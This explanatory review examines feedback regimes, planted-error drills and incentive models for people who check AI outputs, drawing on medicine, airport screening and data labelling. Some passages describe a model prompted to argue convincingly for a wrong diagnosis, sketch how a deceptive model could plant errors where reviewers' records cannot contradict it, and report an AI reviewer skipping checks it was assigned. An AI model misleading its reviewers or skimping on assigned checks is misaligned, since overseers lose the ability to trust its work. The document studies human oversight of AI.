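# Blame-free and punitive feedback in training people to check AI outputs

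## The reviewer's task and the possible responses to a missed error

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor might read a drafted letter before it goes to a patient, or a programmer might read generated code before merging it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Reviewers still miss some errors, and when one is discovered the employer has to respond. Blame-free feedback tells the reviewer about the mistake and how to catch the next one, without penalising them. Punitive feedback adds a penalty, such as lost pay, public naming, a report to a manager or discipline. No published trial seems to have compared the two among people who check AI outputs, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

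Here, a reviewer is a person who checks AI outputs and can accept, correct or reject them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the job into monitoring (looking for signs that something is wrong) and intervening (doing something about it), and a reviewer can fail at either.

When patients message a doctor through an online portal, a language model can draft a reply for the doctor to send, edit or replace. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of such tools. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch-language deployment in which clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. One draft told a patient with norovirus to wait until three weeks had passed before sending in a stool sample. The clinician's reply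 said four weeks, named the test the patient was due to have, and explained what would follow if the value came back high. Nothing in the draft looks odd on its face, and improving it took knowledge of the patient and the test.

That kind of checking is slow. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), an account of research on 146,000 portal conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. If so, the drafts save time mainly for doctors who check them lightly, which gives doctors an incentive to rush the review that is meant to catch errors.

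### Four outcomes

The reported error rate for drafts depends on the model and on how errors are counted. In one simulated study that Hu and colleagues summarise, about 7% of drafts by GPT-4, a model from 2023, posed a risk of severe harm or death. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 AI-written clinical notes. However, changing only the instructions to their AI verifiers changed the share of suspected errors that the verifiers confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The figures below are therefore invented. Suppose the doctor reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 10 contain an error that matters.

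| | Draft is wrong (10) | Draft is correct (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor flags or corrects it | Hit: 6 | False alarm: 50 |
| Doctor accepts it | Miss: 4 | Correct acceptance: 940 |

This doctor makes the right call on 946 drafts. A colleague who approved everything unread would make the right call on 990, so overall accuracy is a useless measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. Of the doctor's 56 flags, 50 are wrong. At fifty drafts a day, the doctor approves about one bad reply a week, usually without finding out, so the employer has few misses to respond to unless it plants known errors in the drafts.

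Psychologists attribute the results in such a table to two things, the reviewer's sensitivity and decision threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The decision threshold is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging an output. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people checking AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, uses the standard symbols *d′* for sensitivity and *c* for the threshold, or criterion.

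In the simplest version of the theory, every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but the bell curves for right and wrong outputs overlap, and the reviewer flags any output whose suspicion level is above a cut-off. Then *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The doctor's hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of about 5% give a *d′* of 0.25 − (−1.64), or roughly 1.9.

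Now suppose the doctor becomes more suspicious but no better at recognising errors. With *d′* fixed at 1.9, raising the hits from 6 to 8 raises the false alarms from 50 to about 145. If the doctor instead learns to recognise errors better, and *d′* rises to about 2.5, the hits can rise to 8 with no extra false alarms. An employer who counts only misses would see the same improvement in both cases. Misses alone are therefore not enough to judge a feedback regime, because a frightened reviewer can reduce them just by flagging more.

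### Why a reviewer misses an error

Some reviewers do not check the outputs. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital and its affiliated university, 56 of whom used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users reported checking an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and nearly two thirds had already met an error that could have affected a patient. People who trusted the tools more checked less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Checking is a professional duty and the figures are self-reported, so the true rate may well be lower.

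Other reviewers look for errors but cannot detect them. Omissions, for example, are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on this. In one study, clinicians had the source document beside them and still found only 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists had the easier task of looking for missing words in text, and their individual catch rates ranged from 42% to 92%. Such a wide range suggests that at least the reviewers with the lowest rates have something to learn.

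A reviewer can also see the problem and stay silent. A junior doctor may suspect that a draft is wrong but approve it because the queue is long or a senior colleague championed the system. Gaube and colleagues list authority and willingness among the conditions for intervening, and they warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up an older account of oversight that requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. How often reviewers stay silent is hard to establish, since the record shows a wrong output and an approval whether the reviewer overlooked the error or noticed it and said nothing.

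Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself, can lead reviewers to miss an error whether or not they looked properly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The radiologists had the images in front of them, but when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher rate than most reviewers would meet, so the size of the effect may not carry over to daily work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is harder to verify.

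Feedback is most likely to help reviewers who miss errors because they don't open the record. Both a penalty and a plain reminder that errors do get through give them a reason to open it, but neither will do much if they lack the time, for example if the schedule allows forty seconds a draft.

When a reviewer checked an output but could not tell that it was wrong, the useful part of feedback is the explanation. A fine for missing an omission does not teach the reviewer how to find omissions, though it may lower their threshold for flagging errors and so cause more false alarms. When the reviewer never had the information needed to catch the error, feedback cannot help them, and the employer has to change the system or the workflow.

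The effect of punishment on silence is the hardest to predict. Penalizing misses gives reviewers a reason not to approve a doubtful draft without comment. But reviewers who are also penalized for false alarms or slowness have a reason to keep quiet, and those who expect blame have a reason not to mention an error they discover after approval. The effect therefore depends on all the penalties a reviewer faces, including the one for misses.

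Deceptive outputs make it even harder to tell wrong from right. Accidental errors can already be hard to see in fluent text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models present fabricated content in the same confident prose as fact. But accidental errors have no particular tendency to occur where a reviewer won't look. A wrong dose may conflict with the medication list, or a false citation may point to a source that doesn't exist. An output designed to mislead can be written to avoid these inconsistencies.

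In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o Mini which disorder goes with wide splitting of the second heart sound. It typically picked the right answer, atrial septal defect. Given a hidden instruction to make a false answer as convincing as possible, it chose aortic stenosis, saying that this condition makes the heart work harder and so alters the timing of the cardiac cycle. Someone who half remembers the cardiology could easily accept this answer. In signal detection terms, deception makes the two bell curves overlap more, and changing the threshold does not reduce the overlap. This small demonstration does not measure how much harder such errors are for working clinicians to catch.

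### What goes into a response

"Punitive" and "blame-free" each combine several choices that an employer could make separately. The employer decides whether to tell the reviewer about the miss, whether to explain which cue gave the error away, who else finds out, what the reviewer loses in money, time or standing, and whether a second or fifth miss brings a different response from the first. A study might compare a blame-free email that reads "you approved a wrong draft on Tuesday" with a fine that comes with a careful explanation of the missed evidence. The email teaches almost nothing and the explanation might teach a lot, so the study would mostly measure the effect of the explanation.

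Mandatory retraining is hard to classify for the same reason. The employer may intend it as help, but it takes an afternoon, and the manager usually knows who had to attend.

Hunter and colleagues' reliance drill is one of the few proposals written for people who review AI outputs. It tests whether a user accepts AI advice that contains a deliberate mistake. For doctors answering patient emails, they suggest corrupting perhaps one draft in a thousand. A doctor who tries to send the bad draft gets an immediate warning. Repeated failures could lead to a course on techniques such as checklists, and if many people fail, the organisation should consider changing how it makes decisions or even removing the AI. The responses escalate as failures accumulate, but Hunter and colleagues do not mention pay or discipline.

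Practices elsewhere combine the choices differently. The table's only example involving AI text is a 2023 case that Ibrahim and colleagues mention, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up.

| Practice | Who tells the person? | Explanation | Who else learns of it | Cost | After repeated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded training, shown at the moment an employee fails a simulated phishing test | The web page behind the link | Usually the cues in that email | The security team, sometimes a manager | A few minutes | Often compulsory training; some employers go further |
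| Fictional weapons in airport X-ray images | The screening software, at once | Where the weapon was | Supervisors, through stored scores | Usually none for a single miss | Typically more training or testing |
| Rejected work on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk | The client | Whatever the client writes | Later clients, through an approval rate | Pay for that task | Loss of access to many tasks |
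| Confidential reports to NASA by US pilots | Nobody; the pilot comes forward | Lessons circulate without names | NASA's analysts | Usually no penalty for an inadvertent violation | A recent earlier violation can remove the protection |
| Court sanction for invented citations | The judge | A written ruling | The public | A $5,000 fine, and embarrassment | Judges can impose more |

Simulated phishing and the X-ray images are both often described as training, but in both somebody keeps a score. Whether that feels like help or surveillance probably depends on what the employer later does with the score. Mechanical Turk's arrangement is harsh in a less obvious way, since each rejection is small but the accumulated rate can shut a worker out. The pilots' scheme differs from the rest because it relies on pilots choosing to report their own mistakes, many of which the authorities would otherwise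 never hear about.

Just culture is a policy of punishing recklessness and intentional harm but not honest mistakes. It falls between a general amnesty and punishing every miss, and someone has to decide whether each miss was honest, reckless or intentional.

Any of these regimes could do well on one result and badly on another. Vigilance is whether reviewers keep catching errors without too many false alarms. Engagement is whether they keep doing the work properly rather than clicking through it, rejecting everything or leaving. Hunter and colleagues worry that even under their mild proposal, staff who expect to be tricked at any moment may become anxious, stop using good advice, or turn to AI tools that the employer does not monitor. Disclosure is whether reviewers report their own misses. A regime could raise vigilance for a month but also stop reviewers from reporting their misses, and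 the employer's figures would look excellent because they would leave out the unreported misses.

The evidence borrowed from other fields covers these results unevenly. Phishing experiments record what thousands of employees click on, but a phishing email is short and employees are rarely paid to inspect it. Incident-reporting schemes, mostly in aviation and medicine, show what people will admit to, but mostly for mistakes they already knew they had made. A doctor who approves a fluent but wrong draft often can't report the error, because they still think the draft was right.

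## Planted errors as tests of reviewers

An employer can only give feedback on a missed error it knows about. When a reviewer flags an output, somebody usually checks it again, so employers tend to find out about false alarms. An accepted output goes to the patient or into the code, and nobody checks it again unless something goes wrong.

An employer can test a reviewer by planting a known mistake in the reviewer's work and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. This takes less work than re-checking a sample of accepted outputs. In the invented example above, the doctor accepted 944 drafts and only 4 of them were wrong, so a second doctor would have to re-read about 236 accepted drafts for each wrong one, and would overlook some of the wrong ones too.

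People who test automated checkers run into the same problem. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human annotators reviewed 316 possible mistakes that an AI tool had flagged in published AI papers. This showed how often the tool's flags were right, but not what share of all the mistakes it had caught. To estimate that share, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 copies of papers and counted how many the tool found.

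Planted errors measure only hits and misses, so a reviewer who rejects everything passes every test. To measure false alarms too, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that review scientific papers, includes one clean copy of each paper beside three altered ones. An employer testing people can get a similar measure by checking the outputs reviewers flag in ordinary work and counting how many have no error.

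### How a reliance drill runs

Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill, a detailed plan for planting errors to test people who use AI at work. They call someone over-reliant if that person follows AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The organisers of a drill therefore need some idea of how well people do without the AI.

The organisers begin by deciding how to impair the AI. The mistake can't be too obvious, but it has to be serious enough that accepting it shows a failure of review. If any error would ruin the result, a small one is enough. Where speed matters, a quick and roughly right answer may be better than a slow exact one, so the organisers have to judge how bad the advice must be before a sensible person would reject it. If they can't choose a threshold, they can plant errors that range from slight to glaring. They can edit the outputs by hand or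 give the model a hidden instruction to get something wrong, as in the heart-sound example.

The next step is a risk assessment. A surprise drill during real work shows how people actually behave, but it puts false information in front of someone who may act on it. A manager can secretly schedule drills so they don't coincide with emergencies, and staff can have the right to suspend a drill. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

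The organisers then run the drill. In the medical email example, they corrupt about one draft in a thousand. The email system can stop the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and the delay does little harm because most of these messages aren't urgent.

Afterwards the organisers check whether anyone acted on the false advice and repair any damage. They also watch morale and hold a debriefing to explain the purpose of the drill. Correction comes last and escalates from a warning to a course.

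At one planted error per thousand drafts, a doctor who handles fifty drafts a day would meet one about every twenty working days, or roughly twelve times a year. A doctor who really catches 60% of such errors would, by luck, catch ten or more of the twelve about 8% of the time and look excellent. A doctor who really catches 80% would catch seven or fewer about 7% of the time. A year of results is enough to justify a warning and a conversation, but it seems a poor basis for docking one person's pay. The same drills across 200 doctors would give 2,400 results a year, which is plenty for estimating how well the hospital's reviewers do on average.

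A failed drill also does not show why a doctor missed the planted error. Software logs could identify the doctors who never opened the record, but that is extra monitoring, which staff may object to.

### A proposed trial, and what has happened since

Hunter and colleagues also sketched a randomised trial to test whether drills work. At least about 150 medical students would each answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another would have AI advice. A third group would have the same advice, except that it would be wrong on one or two unscored questions, after which the researchers would tell the students how they had done before they continued. The researchers would count the questions on which students with AI did worse than students without it, and check whether the drill reduced that number. They would also compare overall scores,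 because students who became too wary would reject good advice.

They mention a possible fourth group, who would receive the wrong advice but get no feedback. Without that group, the trial couldn't separate the effect of being told about a mistake from the effect of having encountered one. Comparing blame-free with punitive feedback would require another group, who would get the same explanation plus a penalty. An hour is also too short to show whether anyone stays vigilant.

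No published account of a workplace reliance drill seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though companies may be running them privately. The closest is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), which used almost the same task as the email example. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, and 13 to 15 of them failed to address the errors adequately. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors had rated the drafts as safe. The simulation measured what doctors catch, but did not test whether feedback would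 help them catch more. Its error rate, more than one draft in five, was also far higher than a drill's.

Other researchers have planted errors for similar purposes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, and varied whether the label said a person or an AI had produced it. Such experiments study how people review and are not workforce training programmes.

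Outside research, some sources suggest planting errors, but there is little sign that organisations do it. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for keeping human review meaningful. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies occasionally inject errors, track whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. This is close to a blame-free drill, but if the results are only shared anonymously, a reviewer who missed an error may not realise it.

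### Airport screening and data labelling

Airports have planted errors in screeners' work for much longer. With threat image projection, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, and the software then shows whether they caught the fictional item.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain why airports show screeners fictional threats. Real threats are so rare that screeners get almost no feedback on whether they would spot one, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. The fictional threats provide that feedback and also make threats more common. In the email drill, by contrast, if 10 drafts in 1,000 are already wrong, one planted error barely changes how often the doctor sees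 an error. The drill would therefore have to work through the feedback and the knowledge that tests occur.

The software also records each screener's hit rate. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before screening again.

Data-labelling platforms run a similar test on their workers, who attach answers to examples, often so that someone can train an AI model on them. The platforms mix in "gold" questions whose answers they already know. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, note that platforms use the results to screen workers, weight each worker's labels, and trigger bonuses or penalties. A worker who fails may therefore lose money or access to the work. Or the platform may quietly give their labels less weight, which protects the data but teaches the worker nothing.

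Gold questions have to change when an AI suggests the answers, because if the AI is right on 99 of 100 gold questions, a worker who copies every suggestion scores 99%. The platform has to show wrong suggestions on purpose to find out whether workers are checking. Yin and colleagues' payment scheme gives workers a bonus for each planted error they correct.

### Altering a good output or reusing a real mistake

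Yin and colleagues describe two ways to get a wrong suggestion to plant. The employer can alter a good output or reuse a past output that the AI got wrong and somebody later corrected.

An employer can easily plant errors in bulk by altering good outputs, and can choose what kind to plant. This is useful for omissions, which reviewers find hard to see. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. These numbers don't carry over to human reviewers, but the test could reveal the missed omissions only because Litvak knew what had been deleted.

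A change in style can give away a planted error, and so can a mistake the AI would never make. A change to a number can also be so small that a careful reviewer may reasonably let it stand, or so big that anyone will notice. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* grades its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant within each type, and the benchmark uses an edit only if it passes an automatic check. An employer could do something similar to learn whether reviewers miss only the hard errors or all of them.

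Nothing in a reused mistake marks it as a test, because the AI really did write it. Yin and colleagues regard this as the harder kind to recognise. They also point out that the employer needs a stock of past mistakes and can't produce new ones on demand.

That stock also contains only mistakes that somebody caught. If reviewers rarely notice omissions, it will contain few of them, and a test built from it will make reviewers look better than they are. The stock also goes out of date as the AI changes. The setting can reveal the test even when the error doesn't. For example, a doctor who receives an old draft also receives an old message, and may remember the patient or notice that the date doesn't fit.

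Airports face a similar choice. An airport can combine the threat and bag images in advance and check that the result looks right, but Riz à Porta and colleagues note that this works only where the screener can't see the real bag. For a doctor's live inbox, altering current drafts is probably more workable, while past mistakes may suit a training session better.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

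Screeners sometimes notice that a threat image is artificial. To find out how often this might happen, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images from one European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the item seemed badly placed or aligned or because the scene was implausible. They judged 8% unrealistic when the item was inside a bag and 65% when it was laid over loose things in a tray.

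These ratings probably overstate how much screeners recognise at work, because the raters had spent an hour learning about the flaws, had no time limit, and could press a button to put a red frame around the planted item. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fictional threats, but if they caught every unrealistic one, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be about 82%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overestimate how well screeners would detect real threats but are still useful for comparing screeners. Screeners who do better on the fictional threats also do better on a certification test.

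Reviewers recognizing some of the tests does less damage if the aim is to keep them checking. Yin and colleagues argue that reviewers have a reason to check an ordinary output as long as they think it might be a test. In one simulation, reviewers underestimated the chance that an ordinary task was a test, putting it at 80% of its true value. The scheme did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. It breaks down when reviewers can pick out every test before doing any work, because then they have no incentive to check the rest. These results come from a model of rational agents, and real reviewers might relax well before that point.

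### Suspicion and trust in the employer

A drill that makes reviewers more suspicious could lead them to reject good outputs, which people already do often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of those cases the advice had been correct. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were poor at telling the two apart (*d′* of about 0.3). The experiment compared several ways of presenting the advice, and these changed how often people followed it but not how well they told good advice from bad. If a drill made reviewers more suspicious without improving their ability to tell good outputs from bad, they would catch more errors but also reject more good work.

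One reply is that too much suspicion wastes less time than too much trust. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check a draft based on how often they believe the AI errs. If the worker underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* but still checks something, the expected loss per task is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at five minutes, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes a task, mostly in later repairs, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes.

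But the model assumes that a suspicious worker only wastes time. It leaves out the harm that worries people about over-suspicious reviewers, which is that they may reject a correct diagnosis or "fix" a correct sentence. So the asymmetry is a decent argument for checking longer but a weak one for flagging more. Hunter and colleagues propose using debriefings to remind doctors that the AI can also catch illnesses they might miss. A debriefing may not be enough, so it would be sensible to count false alarms before and after a drill as well.

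Reviewers may also resent an employer that tries to trick them. However, an employer can run drills without hiding that they happen. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, workers know how often planted errors occur and what they earn for catching one, but not which items contain them. An employer could likewise announce the rate, explain who sees the results, and promise not to use them for discipline.

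It is unclear whether that promise would preserve trust among AI reviewers. The promise would also be hard to keep if a manager could see that one doctor had failed six drills in a row. Simulated phishing, the model for Hunter and colleagues' drills, offers more experience of testing employees by deception.

### Errors from a deceptive model

About a quarter of the airport images looked unrealistic to screeners. In one, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The software had placed the gun without accounting for what screeners would find hard to see. Many planted errors in AI outputs have the same weakness. An employer who swaps a number or deletes an allergy may not choose a change that a tired doctor would overlook, and a real mistake reused as a test was usually an accident, not designed to be hard to spot.

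Giving a model a hidden instruction to mislead comes closer to imitating a deceptive system, because the model picks the wrong answer and writes the justification for it. But in the heart-sound example, the model had only one exam question to work with. A deceptive system that drafted a doctor's email could get nearly everything right and mislead only about patients whose records contain nothing to contradict it. Corrupting one draft in a thousand at random doesn't reproduce that. A harder drill would let a person or a model study the records and the doctor's habits, try to get errors past the doctor, and keep the attempts that worked. It would also be riskier, so it probably belongs in a training environment.

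Yin and colleagues partly defend unrealistic errors, arguing that they can still be useful if finding them takes the same checking as finding real ones. A doctor who gets used to opening the record because of altered doses is better placed to notice a misleading claim about a dose. This helps with reviewers who don't open the record, but not with a doctor who reads all of it and finds that the false statement fits. That doctor could have a perfect score on ordinary drills.

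## What incentive models predict

An employer who discovers a miss can reward hits, penalise misses, or just explain the mistake. Economic models suggest how each choice affects a reviewer who weighs rewards and penalties against the effort of checking. The models below deal separately with how hard a reviewer checks, how suspicious they must be before they act, and whether they report a miss they notice later. They are too simple to forecast anyone's behaviour precisely, but they show which way an incentive pushes and roughly how large it has to be.

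### Paying for accurate work

Paying reviewers for accuracy works less well when the AI is good, because it is accurate without their help. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their work, explains that reviewers of a reliable AI spend most of their effort on outputs that were already right, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as the AI improves. An employer may then rationally delay adopting the better AI, choose a worse one that keeps people alert, or drop the review and accept occasional failures.

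Yin and colleagues proved a more general version in 2026. In their model the AI makes an error with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs them *c*(*e*), and corrects an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − *p* + *p·q*(*e*). The employer can see whether outputs are correct but not how much effort the reviewer makes.

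Suppose that *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If the employer pays a reward *R* for every correct output, the reviewer expects

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

More effort raises the expected reward at the rate *pR* and the reviewer's cost at the rate *e*, so the reviewer stops at *e* = *pR*. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, the employer must set *R* at 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and at 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in both cases. The employer pays about 95 per error caught with the worse AI and about a million with the better one, almost all of it for outputs the AI got right.

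For any pay that is linear in accuracy, Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Random spot checks don't reduce it, because an employer that inspects one output in ten has to pay ten times as much for each one that passes. Under more complicated rules based on accuracy, the payment can grow more slowly, but for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk it must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*), which has no upper limit. The payment grows because effort can only move accuracy within a band of width *p* just below 100%, so pay has to rise very steeply within that band.

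The proof of that second result requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can tailor the rule to it. At *p* = 0.001, for example, a bonus of about 824 for every batch of 1,000 outputs without a single error would also produce an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of 0.5 per output instead of 500. But the employer would have to check the whole batch again to make sure it had no errors. The bonus would also depend heavily on luck, since the reviewer would earn it 61% of the time and someone who checked nothing would earn it 37% of the time. The need for infinitely large accuracy pay is therefore less of a practical obstacle than the difficulty of measuring accuracy and its weak link to effort.

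### Bonuses and fines for planted errors

By planting errors, the employer can reward effort without waiting for the AI to make mistakes. Suppose it plants errors in a share *ρ* of outputs and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's expected payoff is now *ρeb* − *e*²/2, so the reviewer chooses *e* = *ρb*. If 5% of outputs contain planted errors and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 regardless of the AI's own error rate. The employer pays an average bonus of 0.25 per output, plus the cost of making the planted errors.

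This keeps the reviewer checking at a fixed cost to the employer, but the checking may not be worth that cost. The same effort finds fewer real errors when errors are rarer, so each one caught costs the employer about 5 in bonuses at *p* = 0.1 and about 530 at *p* = 0.001. Lijo calculates when to stop checking. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to clean up after one that gets through, checking saves time only while the AI is wrong in more than about 0.85% of drafts. An employer would need about 352 error-free audited drafts to be 95% confident that the AI was below that rate. For a medical error that harms someone, the break-even rate would be far lower and the number of error-free audits needed far higher.

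Yin and colleagues consider a bonus only. As an illustration, suppose the employer also charges a fine *F* for each planted error the reviewer misses. The reviewer then expects

*ρ*[*eb* − (1 − *e*)*F*] − *e*²/2,

and the best effort is *e* = *ρ*(*b* + *F*). A bonus of 10, a fine of 10, or a bonus and a fine of 5 each all produce an effort of 0.5. In every case, catching the planted error leaves the reviewer 10 better off than missing it, and only that difference affects effort.

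The same result holds in a more elaborate model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), where workers also choose whether to use the AI at all. Workers gain from success and lose from failure, and only the sum of the gain and the loss affects how hard they check. On this view, punitive feedback has no special power to make people careful, because a bonus for success produces as much effort as a fine of the same size for failure.

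The bonus makes the job more attractive than the fine does. At an effort of 0.5, the reviewer gains an average of 0.25 per output under the bonus and loses 0.25 under the fine. After subtracting the cost of effort, the reviewer is 0.125 better off with the bonus and 0.375 worse off with the fine. An employer that uses fines therefore has to add 0.5 per output to basic pay to make the job equally attractive. Otherwise, some reviewers will leave, probably starting with those who have the best offers elsewhere.

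*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) includes this decision in its model. Workers can take an outside option, and pay can't fall below zero, which limits any fine to money the employer would otherwise have paid. Fahn, Li and Sun assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Rewarding care then becomes more expensive, and some firms respond by turning well-paid jobs that demand effort into low-paid ones that don't. A reviewer's job could then become approving AI outputs without checking them.

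Risk aversion also makes fines motivate more than bonuses of the same size. Most people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, partly because money matters more to them when they have less of it. If a reviewer normally earns 100 and values money logarithmically, a fine of 10 motivates about a tenth more than a bonus of 10, and a fine of 50 motivates about 70% more than a bonus of 50. The difference hardly matters for small sums but could matter a lot for dismissal. But a risk-averse reviewer will want extra pay for taking the risk, since even careful people miss some planted errors by bad luck.

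### What the effort model leaves out

Blame-free feedback has no *b* or *F* in the effort model, but it can affect effort by changing what the reviewer believes. Reviewers respond to the error rate they expect. Under accuracy pay, a reviewer who thinks the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it is will put in a tenth of the effort they would if they knew the true rate. Telling them about an error they missed can correct that belief without any sanction.

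*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects and do less on each one as their opinion of the AI rises. If they overrate the AI, they can cut their effort faster than it improves, so that a better AI produces worse results overall. Correcting their beliefs then helps. But if they underrate the AI, correcting them leads them to do less on each project, and the firm may prefer to leave them cautious. Accurate feedback such as "the AI was right in 999 of your last 1,000 drafts" could therefore reduce checking.

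Lijo tested how beliefs about the error rate affect an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing figures from company filings. In the key comparison, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it checked every draft at least partly and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with an error. The model corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so errors got through only because it hadn't looked at those lines. In a third version, adding a warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. For 26 of the 40 drafts, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. This is weak evidence about people, because the model's instructions specified the costs of checking and of errors, but it suggests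 that a general reminder to be careful is a poor substitute for an accurate error rate.

The smooth effort curve is also a simplification. It implies that even a tiny bonus produces a little checking, but a doctor has to open the patient's record before they can check anything. Suppose opening it costs 0.2 on top of the ordinary cost of effort. With *ρ*(*b* + *F*) at 0.5, the doctor can gain at most 0.125 from checking, so they don't open the record. Their effort stays at zero until *ρ*(*b* + *F*) exceeds about 0.63, then jumps to 0.63. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps, in which a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the worker from checking to pure delegation. Similarly, when Lijo gave his AI reviewer the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews.

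Such a reviewer may have an accurate view of the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a condition under which a rational person accepts AI advice even though they would be more likely to get the answer right alone, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. An employer could address this by rewarding the checking itself where software can record it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, such rewards lead more workers to check what they delegate, though the effect depends on the worker's ability. Reviewers could also earn these rewards by opening the record without reading it.

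More effort won't help much if the reviewer can't recognise the errors. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 diagnostic cases. The clinician matched the expert diagnosis on every condition in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI. They estimate that the clinician was making about 90% of the greatest checking effort in the data but catching only 9% of the AI's errors. They present this as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of it, and one clinician is limited evidence. But if the estimate is even roughly right, neither a bonus nor a fine could have increased the clinician's effort much.

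Time also limits what penalties can achieve. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the time available. Reviewing fifty drafts at ten minutes each takes 500 minutes, but an eight-hour day has 480. When there isn't enough time to review every draft properly, a larger penalty can only move attention from one draft to another. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

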